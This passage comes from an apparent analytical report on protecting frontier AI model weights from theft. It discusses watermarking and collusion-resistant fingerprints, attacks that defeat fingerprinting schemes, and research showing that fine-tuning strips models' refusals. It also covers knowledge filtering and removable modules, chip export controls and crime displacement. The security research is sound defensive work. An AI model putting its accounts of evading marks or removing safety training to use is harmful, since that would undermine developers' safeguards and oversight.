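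An owner needs many pairs because each may work only once. Proving a theft can reveal the question, and other thieves can then avoid it. Asking many questions also makes a false match less likely. Since the owner chooses each answer at random from three words, an unrelated model has at most a one-in-three chance of giving it. If the owner asks M questions, the chance that an unrelated model gives at least m of the secret answers is at most:

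exp(−(2 ÷ M) × (m − M ÷ 3)²)

If a suspected copy gives 6 of 10 secret answers, the formula guarantees only that the chance of a coincidence is below 25%. If the copy gives 60 of 100, the chance is below one in a million.

### A different mark for each copy

An owner who wants to find the source of a leak has to mark every copy differently. Uchida and colleagues suggested this in 2017 for models that an owner gives to several recipients. Film studios were already doing it in 2004, when they traced pirated films to the actor Carmine Caridi through marks on the tapes he had received as an Academy Awards voter. Caridi had passed the tapes to an acquaintance, and the Academy expelled him.

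At least one leading AI company has watermarked a model it gave to customers. After a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the leaked version was watermarked. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer whose employee leaked it.

A developer could do the same for its own servers. The mark by Brown and colleagues takes only a tenth of a second to compute, so the developer could put a new one into a server's copy every time the server loads the model. The mark would show only when the server loaded the model, but that would help narrow down when the thief copied it. If a server loaded the model on Monday and again on Friday, a thief whose copy has Monday's mark probably took it from the server's memory between those days. Investigators could then focus on people and accounts with access to that server in that period.

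Training one set of small add-ons takes far less computing than separately training thousands of copies to give different secret answers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes such add-ons for models that send each token to a few of many specialized parts, called experts. When a prompt contains a secret trigger, an add-on changes which experts process it. If a customer's code has eight positions with six possible values each, the owner needs 48 add-ons, which can form almost 1.7 million codes. To make a new copy, the owner merges the eight add-ons for that customer's code into the weights, without further training.

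In its designers' own tests on five models, this system identified the right customer up to 100% of the time from the weights and at least 98.8% of the time from the answers. Liu and colleagues assume that the thief can't get the original, unmarked weights. At a frontier developer, a thief who reaches the machine that makes the marked copies might be able to take the originals.

### When thieves compare their copies

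Someone with several marked copies can find parts of the marks by comparing the copies, which are otherwise identical. They can then mix the copies to create a version whose mark matches none of the originals. One thief who steals copies from three sites can do this as easily as three customers who conspire.

| Position in the mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
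| Copy A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixed copy has a new mark, but positions 1, 4, 5 and 8 are unchanged because the three copies agree there. Comparing the copies therefore doesn't reveal that those positions contain part of the mark. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, used such undetected positions to design marks that identify at least one of the copies behind a mixture.

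For each position in the mark, the owner secretly picks a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and gives each copy a 1 with that probability. When a mixed copy turns up, the owner compares its mark with every copy's mark and awards each copy points for the values they share, with many more points for a rare value than for a common one.

Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of having a 1 at some position, and the mixed copy has a 1 there. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) describes a version in which every copy with a 1 there gets 3 points and every copy with a 0 loses a third of a point. A copy that wasn't used in the mixture averages 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0 points. The copies in the mixture score higher over many positions, because the mixed copy has to match them wherever they all agree.

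Laarhoven and de Weger proved that a mark of this length is enough:

length = 23.79 × c² × ln(n ÷ ε)

Here c is the number of copies that thieves might combine, n is the number of copies in existence, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and ln is the natural logarithm. For three combined copies out of 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of a false accusation, the length is 23.79 × 9 × ln(1,000,000), or about 2,960 bits. Tardos's original version needed about 12,600 bits.

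In this example, the owner accuses the holder of any copy that scores more than about 334 points. An innocent copy's score typically falls within about 54 points of zero, so it is very unlikely to reach the threshold. The three guilty copies average about 700 points, no matter how the thieves choose among the values they can see. If the thieves lowered one copy's score, they would raise the others.

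The mark's length has to grow with the square of the number of combined copies. Protection against six combined copies takes about 11,800 bits, four times as many as for three. If nobody combined copies, 10 bits would be enough to tell 1,000 of them apart.

Model weights have more room for long marks than films do. In *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues put the capacity of a typical video system at about seven bits per minute. At that rate, a 2,960-bit mark would need a seven-hour film. A language model might need only six layers, if each can carry as many bits as the layer that Brown and colleagues tested. The mark would have to be somewhat longer to allow for reading errors.

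Nasery, Hayase and colleagues give each pair of secret question and answer to a random selection of copies, so that any few copies share some pairs. In a simulation with 2,048 copies, they almost always identified one of three combined copies when each carried about 500 pairs. Running several models to compare their answers also multiplies the computing bill, which discourages combining many copies.

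*BlackCATT* (2026) studied models that several organizations train together and found that simple individual marks identified a single leaker well but failed when participants combined their copies. Tardos's proof assumes that thieves can't change a part of the mark that looks the same in all their copies, but someone who trains the combined model further might damage those parts by accident.

### Tests against a determined thief

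Most designers test whether a mark survives changes any user might make, such as further training. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) instead tests ten schemes against an attacker who has the weights, runs the model as a public service and wants to avoid identification. The attacker knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secret questions.

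The attacks defeated nine of the ten schemes in 94% to 100% of checks, and the tenth in 65%, while the model stayed useful to customers. The scheme with 24,576 pairs was one of those that failed every time. Several of the people who designed that scheme also worked on the new study, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak.

All ten schemes rely on the model's answers, so the results provide little evidence about marks that the owner reads directly from the weights. Designers of newer weight marks report much better results. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives each user's copy its own mark and reports that the mark withstood every attack tried, including combining copies from different users. Liu and colleagues also report strong resistance to removal. But both teams tested their own designs, and the 2025 results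 for the ten schemes suggest that such claims may not survive a serious attempt to defeat the marks.

For now, an owner can reasonably expect marks to catch a careless thief, such as a customer's employee who posts the file unchanged. A company that plans to sell a stolen model for months has the motive and the time to look for a way to evade them.

### False accusations and a thief's own mark

Škorić and colleagues argue that the chance of accusing an innocent person must be extremely small, because otherwise every accusation becomes doubtful. Missing a thief is less serious for a film company, which can collect more evidence from the next leaked film. An AI developer may get only one chance, so it has more reason to want both errors to be unlikely.

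Checking a stolen model against the marks of many copies makes a false match more likely. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, an owner who checks 1,000 marks should expect about one. Laarhoven and de Weger's formula accounts for this by making the mark longer when there are more copies.

A correct match shows which copy was stolen, but not who stole it. If hackers steal the model from a cloud company, the mark will trace to that company's server, even though its staff may have done nothing wrong. The developer still needs access logs and other evidence before accusing anybody.

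A dishonest developer that knows every customer's mark could also put one into a file, leak it and blame the customer. *An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) proposes a way to give buyers marks that the seller doesn't know. A simpler precaution would be to have an independent party make the marks and keep the records.

Thieves can also add their own mark and claim the model, which Guo and colleagues call an ambiguity attack. If the stolen copy contains both marks, the owner can show an earlier version without the thief's mark, while the thief probably has no version without the owner's.

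With the method by Uchida and colleagues, a thief who has the file can choose a key that makes it appear to contain any message, without changing the weights. A court should therefore accept a key only if its owner can prove that it existed before the dispute. The owner could deposit the key with a notary, or publish a hash of it, which would prove the date without revealing the key. If the key is fixed in advance, an unrelated model has about a 1 in 10^38 chance of matching all 128 bits of a record.

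### How people argued two cases of suspected copying

In 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Llama3-V's code had much the same structure with different names. The team replied that it had used only the Chinese model's tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

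The strongest evidence came from an ability that the Chinese researchers had not intended as a watermark. They had taught their model to read characters on ancient bamboo strips, using unpublished images they had scanned and labeled themselves. Llama3-V could read the characters too, and it made many of the same mistakes. Similar training could explain shared correct answers, but shared mistakes on unpublished material are hard to explain without copying. The Llama3-V team withdrew the model, and two of its members apologized.

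In 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro MoE model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group compared how widely the weights varied from layer to layer in each model and reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match. Huawei denied the claim. Models with similar designs may develop similar patterns, so a high correlation is weak evidence unless unrelated models score much lower. A secret mark avoids this problem because its owner can calculate in advance how likely a chance match is.

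In both cases, the weights of the suspected copy were public, so anyone could examine them. If a company sold a stolen model only through a website, its accusers would have much less evidence to examine.

### Who would worry about a mark

Zhu and colleagues call watermarking "inherently passive", because it may help owners detect a theft but can't stop anyone from using the model. A marked copy runs as well as an unmarked one. Marks can therefore deter a thief only by making identification more likely or its consequences worse, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

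Commercial rivals have the most to fear from being identified, because they have to show a model to the public to sell it. Suppose a rival values a copy at $500 million and would lose $200 million through lawsuits and lost customers if someone identified it as the thief. With the other figures from the earlier payoff formula, a 30% chance of identification leaves an expected gain of $10 million. If marks raise that chance to 60%, the rival expects to lose $50 million.

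However, the rival could use the stolen copy to train a new model and sell that instead. The new model would have different weights, so it wouldn't contain a mark placed in the original weights. It probably wouldn't give the secret answers either, unless the rival happened to use similar questions in training. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues mention research in which statistical marks in a model's text passed to a model trained on that text. But developers often add such marks with separate software on their own servers, which a thief doesn't have to run.

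Marks should also deter insiders, especially if each server's copy has its own. A mark that narrows a theft to one server and four days may leave only a few employees to investigate. Like access logs, marks are much less of a deterrent to someone who plans to leave the country before an investigation. A criminal gang that runs the model in private has little to fear from a mark, but if it sells access, one of its customers could be working for the owner and check for the mark.

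Like the stickers on Welsh doors, an announcement that the developer marks its weights could deter thieves without revealing the keys or the marked layers. The developer should tell employees and customers with access directly, since they are the most likely to be identified.

Marks are least likely to deter states. An intelligence service can run a copy in a closed facility without ever letting the owner query it or handing the file to a court. If a defector or another country's spies later obtained part of the file, a mark could help prove the theft and support sanctions. But by then the copy may be out of date, and the service may already have had most of the benefit.

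## Limiting what a copy can do and how long it stays useful

A watermark does little to deter an intelligence service that runs a stolen copy in private. To reduce what such a thief gains, the owner has to make the copy less useful, for example by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights or by shortening the time before the copy is outdated. Governments can also make a stolen model harder to run or sell.

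### Refusals are easy to remove

Someone with the weights can usually train away a model's refusals, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to prevent this. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defenses. They attacked each model in nine ways and counted only attacks that left it with at least 90% of its original score on a knowledge test. A grader rated the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, where 1 meant full, specific and convincing help.

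Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. Larger models were no harder to change. Training on 64 harmful examples was enough to bring a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to 0.93.

TAR, a defense that simulates attacks during training, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers, and no company could sell a model that had lost so much ability.

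Designers often report that their defenses withstand thousands of steps of further training, but outside testers usually break them within several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still lists resistance to tampering among the central unsolved problems. Both works are about models that anyone may download, but a thief can modify stolen weights just as freely.

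### Leaving knowledge out of training

Knowledge that a model never learned is harder to bring out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing biology texts that might help someone make a biological weapon. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In some versions, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

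The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed subjects. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The filtering withstood this training and lasted more than ten times as long as defenses added after training.

That attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, it would cost about $100, so computing power is no obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training material to be harder to get. The fairly harmless documents they used, along with the related tests, cost more than $200,000 to produce. A state with its own biologists could afford much more. Filtering therefore protects better against amateurs and criminals, who would struggle to assemble the missing material, than against states.

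Filtered models can also use information they are given, and they answered well when the researchers included a passage with the answer. A second defense, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no model withstood further training combined with such a passage.

More precise filters may work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did about as well as guessing on medical exam questions, with no noticeable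 loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is more than 1,500 times as large as the largest model tested.

Filtering also works best for knowledge that the model's other abilities don't depend on. A model can write essays and software without knowing much virology. Hacking skills would be much harder to remove, because finding a flaw to exploit it is mostly the same work as finding it to fix it.

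### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer can train on the sensitive text instead of discarding it, and collect what the model learns from it in a separate set of parameters. *Gradient Routing* (2024) used this approach to reduce a small model's knowledge of virology, and the reduction persisted after the researchers retrained the model on virology text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for the sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about that subject, it uses all its parameters to predict the text, but only the reserved ones change. When the text is clearly about something else, the model trains with the reserved parameters switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. When it is uncertain whether the text is about the subject,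 all the parameters can change. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Researchers used this method to remove biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore the knowledge, the same amount as with strict data filtering. A method that tries to erase the knowledge after training required 13 million. The new method preserved more of the model's other knowledge than filtering did, but the model needed about 6% more computation to learn general subjects equally well.

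In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues from AE Studio and Anthropic extended this to several subjects at once. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language to a model with 800 million parameters. A developer can delete any combination of the four, so one training run can produce 16 versions. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and the results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

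The method also works better than filtering when labels are missing, which matters because nobody can label trillions of words perfectly. When the researchers removed half the labels, the model without its modules predicted the sensitive text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Once a module specializes in a subject, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on that subject.

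Even 60% leaves a lot of knowledge, though some of it is general skill at predicting text. The gap widens in larger models, but Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as in the Deep Ignorance tests. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. It also says some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

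If the method works at full scale, a developer could delete the virology module from nearly all its servers and keep the complete model at one well-guarded site for approved laboratories. Someone who stole the weights from a server anywhere else would get a model with little knowledge of virology.

The module would then need especially strong protection because it is small. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module was about 6% of the size of the rest. At that ratio, the module for a 3.6-terabyte model would be about 220 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who already had the main model could send the module out in 22 days, while the complete file would take 360 days. The owner could keep the module encrypted whenever no approved customer is using it.

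### Tools and data that stay on the owner's servers

A model needs other software, called a harness or scaffold, to work as an agent. The harness gives the model instructions, lets it use tools such as a file editor, and controls what stays in its memory during a long task. If a large part of an agent's performance came from the harness, a thief with only the weights would get a much weaker product.

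On coding tasks, recent measurements suggest that the thief would lose little by running the model in free software. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared the same models in Anthropic's Claude Code and in mini-SWE-agent, a free program that gives the model a single tool, a command line. Over about 445 tasks, the average difference across four models was 0.2 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in the free program. Some models were exceptions, including one that solved 14 percentage points more of the hardest tasks in a different free harness.

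Other tests also found little difference in success between harnesses. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the companies' own harnesses with METR's simple general ones and found no significant difference in how long a task the models could handle. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of harness explained 0.3%. But Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness (2.6 million) as in another (1.3 million).

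Earlier comparisons found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, as well as gaps of 34 points on another test. *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best harness gained about as much as choosing the best model on a test of command-line work. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found cases where one harness cost about 100 times as much as another for the same accuracy.

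Part of the disagreement is about method. Most of the earlier comparisons ran each combination once, although Liu and Han report that identical runs can differ by up to six points. Some also compared a specialized harness with a poor general one. A thief can try several free harnesses and keep the best, so the small differences probably better reflect what the thief would lose. However, these tests mostly involved tasks that one agent could finish alone. A private system for coordinating thousands of agents might be worth more, but none of these studies measured that.

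Even the larger effects would rarely deter a thief. Suppose a stolen copy performs at 83% of its original level, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in the standard harness compared with Claude Code, and loses value in proportion. The usable share in the earlier payoff formula then falls from 0.9 to about 0.75, and a thief who values a copy at $500 million still expects to gain $40 million, down from $55 million. A harness that used 100 times as many tokens would hurt a company selling access, but it would raise the cost of the simulated network attack described earlier only from $85 to $8,500, which a state could easily pay.

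A harness is also hard to keep secret if customers run it on their own computers. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's software leaked by accident in March 2026. They suggest that developers could make a harness depend on tools that run only on the developer's servers. A developer could also train a model to rely so heavily on a private harness that it works badly in any other. Liu and Han cite research in which models trained on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. A thief could probably train the copy to use a new harness, but that would take some skill and data.

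O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keeping it in a database that trusted users' models can search. A thief who took only the weights wouldn't get the database. This protects private material, such as a drug company's unpublished results, but not public papers, which a thief could collect anyway.

Developers should also keep their training know-how and serving software secret, but a thief can run stolen weights without the know-how and can adapt free serving software.

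### Fewer copies, for less time

Every additional copy gives thieves another opportunity. Suppose each site that holds a model has a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 33% with 20 sites and about 10% with five.

A popular model has to run in many places, but developers also have copies that don't serve customers. The training program regularly saves the weights in case a machine fails, and the last of these snapshots are almost as good as the finished model. Researchers make more copies for experiments. Developers can delete most of both kinds of copies and encrypt the rest without customers noticing.

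Shortening the time between finishing a model and releasing it also helps, since a stolen copy is worth most before anyone can pay to use the original. But developers use part of that time for safety tests, which they shouldn't cut short. They could instead keep the finished model at one or two sites until just before the release.

When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to a limited group of organizations in April 2026, it probably needed fewer servers to run the model, and fewer people outside the company had access. But the restriction also made a stolen copy worth more, because everyone else had no legal way to use the model. Restricting a release to give defenders a head start therefore makes sense only if the developer guards the weights more closely than those of an ordinary model.

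When a company quickly replaces a model with a better one, a rival that can rent the new model has less reason to steal the old one. This does less to deter criminals whom the company has banned or states that don't want an American company to see their requests.

### Old models that companies promise to keep

Developers could prevent later theft of retired models by deleting their weights, but Anthropic has promised not to. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) says the company will keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The same applies to models with significant internal use from that announcement onward. Anthropic's reasons include research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It still retires models because the cost of serving them grows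 roughly in line with their number. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates the first full retirement under this policy to January 5, 2026.

Keeping retired models gives Anthropic a growing archive to protect, but the company can encrypt models that nobody is running and split the key among several sites. Most thieves have little use for an old model. An exception might be someone who is attached to a retired model and wants to make it available to everyone.

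Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. That would put their weights back on working servers, where they are easier to steal, but it would also give people a legal way to use them. A developer can also publish a model's weights, as xAI did with Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025, so that nobody needs to steal them. It should do this only if it is comfortable with anyone having the model.

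### Denying thieves the chips

Even a perfect copy of a model is of little use to a thief who can't get enough chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times.

Smugglers have weakened these controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

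At about $30,000 per chip, that one case involved about 5,000 chips. A model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 24, so these chips could run more than 200 copies. The number of chips in the think tank's middle estimate could run nearly 6,000 copies. Export controls can therefore hinder a thief who wants to sell a stolen model on a large scale or use it to train a new one, but not a state that runs it privately. They might be more effective against a country with few chips and no smuggling network.

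A thief can also rent chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Such checks would make it riskier for a criminal to rent 24 chips for a year, though a front company with a plausible business might pass them. The cloud company also can't easily tell which model a customer is running. A trusted execution environment, which hides an owner's weights from the cloud company's staff, would hide stolen weights too.

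### Denying them the market

A company that sells a stolen model has customers and assets to lose, but penalties have often been small and late. Sinovel, a Chinese manufacturer, obtained AMSC's wind turbine software in 2011. An American jury convicted it in 2018, and the judge put AMSC's losses at more than $550 million. Sinovel received the maximum fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million. These penalties totaled about a tenth of the loss and came seven years after the theft, and a stolen model would have been obsolete for most of that time.

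Trade measures can be faster because the US government can put a foreign company on an export blacklist without a trial, which cuts it off from American chips and software. Blocking the stolen product is harder because an AI company in another country sells its service entirely as data. The US International Trade Commission can bar imports made with stolen trade secrets, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that its power covers physical goods, not data sent over the internet.

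Scrap metal provides some evidence that closing a market can reduce theft. In December 2012 England and Wales banned dealers from paying cash for scrap, so sellers could no longer be anonymous. Home Office researchers later found that the ban and related police work had reduced metal theft, even after accounting for falling metal prices. Thieves had depended on a limited number of dealers, whom the government could license and inspect. Someone who sells access to a stolen model likewise depends on cloud hosts, payment companies and app stores, but a thief who uses the model privately does not.

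### What the owner gives up

The main objection to limiting what a copy can do is that customers buy the same abilities that thieves want, so making a model worse would make its weights less worth stealing but also make it less useful to customers.

How much this matters depends on the ability. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from a model, 1% of it from customers who need advanced virology and 40% from programmers. One thief wants its virology ability and another its programming ability. Each values a full copy at $500 million, and losing the ability they want lowers the usable share of that value from 0.9 to 0.1. The other figures are the same as in the earlier payoff formula.

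| Owner's choice | Sales lost per year | Gain for the thief who wants virology | Gain for the thief who wants programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both abilities in every copy | None | $55m | $55m |
| Remove virology from every copy | $100m | −$25m | $55m |
| Keep virology at one secure site only | Close to none | −$25m at any other site | $55m |
| Remove programming from every copy | $4bn | $55m | −$25m |

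Removing virology from the model lowers its value to one thief far more than its value to the owner, especially if approved customers can still use that ability at one site. No company would remove programming. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for any dangerous ability that few customers pay for and that training can separate from the model's other abilities.

The other measures also differ in how much they cost the developer. Deleting spare copies costs almost nothing, as long as enough backups remain. Chip controls mainly hurt chipmakers. A restricted release is expensive because the developer gives up most sales during the period when a stolen copy would be most valuable.

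Commercial rivals want the abilities that sell best, so removing rarely used knowledge won't deter them. Criminals and states that want a model for hacking are only slightly easier to deter this way, because hacking depends on the programming skills that customers pay for. Limiting what a copy can do works best against someone who wants help with a biological weapon and lacks the experts to teach the model the removed knowledge.

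## Where thieves turn instead: displacement

A thief who finds the weights too hard to steal, or not worth stealing, may give up, or may instead attack a different company, bribe an employee or copy the model's abilities some other way. Criminologists call this shift displacement, and critics of crime prevention have long argued that it cancels out most of the gains. Studies of ordinary crime suggest that it cancels out less than that, but they mostly concern offenders who are fairly easy to discourage.

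### Five ways a crime can move

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, distinguishes five forms of displacement. All of them could happen with model weights.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | The thief strikes before an announced protection takes effect |
| Place | The thief takes the same model from a cloud company's data center instead of the developer's own |
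| Target | The thief steals a different developer's model |
| Method | The thief bribes an employee instead of hacking the servers |
| Offense | The thief opens accounts under false names and distills the model |

Displacement is benign if the new crime does less harm than the old one, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign if it does more. A measure can be worthwhile even if it causes unwelcome displacement. For example, a measure that prevents 100 crimes in one district but causes 50 in the next still prevents 50 overall.

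Protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Guerette attributes this partly to offenders not knowing how far the protection extends. A thief who reads that two AI developers have encrypted their weights might assume that the others have too.

### What 102 evaluations found

The most cited figures come from Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*. They reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention that had looked for either effect. Many evaluations checked for several forms of these effects, so the review covered 572 examinations in total.

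| Form | Examinations | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offense | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, displacement and diffusion were about equally common, but only because diffusion to nearby places was so frequent. In the 300 examinations of other forms, 28% found displacement and 17% found diffusion. These other forms matter more for weights. A burglar may avoid the streets around a well-guarded street, but a hacker has no similar reason to avoid one AI company because another has improved its security.

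Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime prevented with the crime that moved to other places. On average, the measures prevented more crime than they displaced, so they still reduced crime overall.

These percentages don't measure how much crime moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which published the guide, the reviewers recorded only whether each examination had evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. Many of the studies had weak designs, and most didn't allow a comparison of displacement with the gains. Researchers can also miss displacement completely because, as Guerette notes, offenders may move to places that supply no data or switch to crimes that victims rarely report. Copying weights leaves so little evidence that researchers would probably miss even more displacement.

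### Policing and the Bogotá experiment

Later reviews of policing reached similar conclusions. In 2011 Kate Bowers and colleagues pooled studies of police operations in small areas and found no significant overall change in crime nearby, with a slight tendency for the benefits to spread. In 2019 Anthony Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of extra policing at crime hot spots and also found that some benefits spread to nearby areas.

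A very large experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, was less encouraging. In 2016 the city randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to receive twice as many police patrols, better services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), by Christopher Blattman and colleagues, reports that after eight months crime on the treated streets had fallen only modestly, and property crime appeared to have moved to nearby streets. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2% to 3%.

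Homicides and rapes seem to have fallen by about 5% across the city, though the evidence is only suggestive. One explanation the researchers offered was that a stronger state presence deters crimes of passion more easily than crimes of calculation. Stealing a frontier model is a highly calculated crime, but encryption protects against theft differently than patrols do. Patrols raise the risk in one place, so a pickpocket can avoid them by walking around the corner. A thief can't get around encryption by taking the same file from another server if that copy is encrypted too.

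### Offenders who don't give up easily

According to Guerette, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, which other methods and targets they know, and how many opportunities they can reach. If the local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant one. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to look for alternatives.

Even motivated offenders need time to find new targets or learn new methods, so crime can fall for a while. This delay helps AI developers more than it helps most victims. If thieves take four months to find another way in, a model with a useful life of five months will by then have lost most of its value to them.

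Criminals are probably more limited than states to the methods they already know. A gang that knows how to break into networks may not know how to recruit an engineer, and would probably try another company's network first. An intelligence service employs both hackers and recruiters, so it can switch methods by giving the job to a different department.

The best-known evidence on determined offenders concerns airplane hijackings. American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler's *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993) analyzes quarterly counts of several types of international terrorist incidents together, from 1968 to 1988, to see whether some rose when others fell. Hijackings fell after the detectors arrived, but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on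 them fell and assassinations rose.

The detectors may explain only part of the fall in hijackings, because around the same time, in February 1973, the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been flying to Havana. Other attacks might have increased even without the detectors.

Later studies support parts of the argument. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero found in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005) that tighter security reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. Cynthia Lum and colleagues concluded in a 2006 review that screening reduced hijackings but may have shifted some terrorists to other attacks. However, Henda Hsu and David McDowall found in 2017 that protecting airports and embassies had not made attacks on them deadlier.

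Hijackers who only wanted a free flight to Cuba resemble the opportunists in most crime studies. An intelligence service that wants a particular model is more like terrorist hijackers, so developers shouldn't count on it to give up.

### What a thief could take instead

The substitutes for stealing a developer's weights differ in what they provide and who can use them.

| Substitute | What the thief gets | Who could use it |
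|---|---|---|
| Another developer's weights | A working copy of a similar model | Anyone who would settle for a similar model |
| A copy at a cloud host | The same model | Any thief who can break into the host |
| A bribed or coerced employee | The same model, and perhaps the methods behind it | States, and rivals willing to take the risk |
| Research ideas and code | Help in building a model | Rivals and states with their own laboratories |
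| Access bought under a false name, or a stolen key | Use of the model until the owner notices, with most safeguards in place | Criminals, and anyone else the developer won't serve |
| Distillation | A model that imitates some of the original's abilities | Rivals with enough chips for training |

The first three still end with stolen weights, so a developer that checks only its own servers can't tell how well its weights are protected. The other three are different offenses, and prosecutors or governments have alleged recent examples of two of them.

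### The engineer who copied Google's plans

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023, Ding uploaded confidential files about Google's AI data centers to a personal account. The files covered Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). A Chinese company had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 Ding founded another, Zhisuan, to build computing platforms for training large models.

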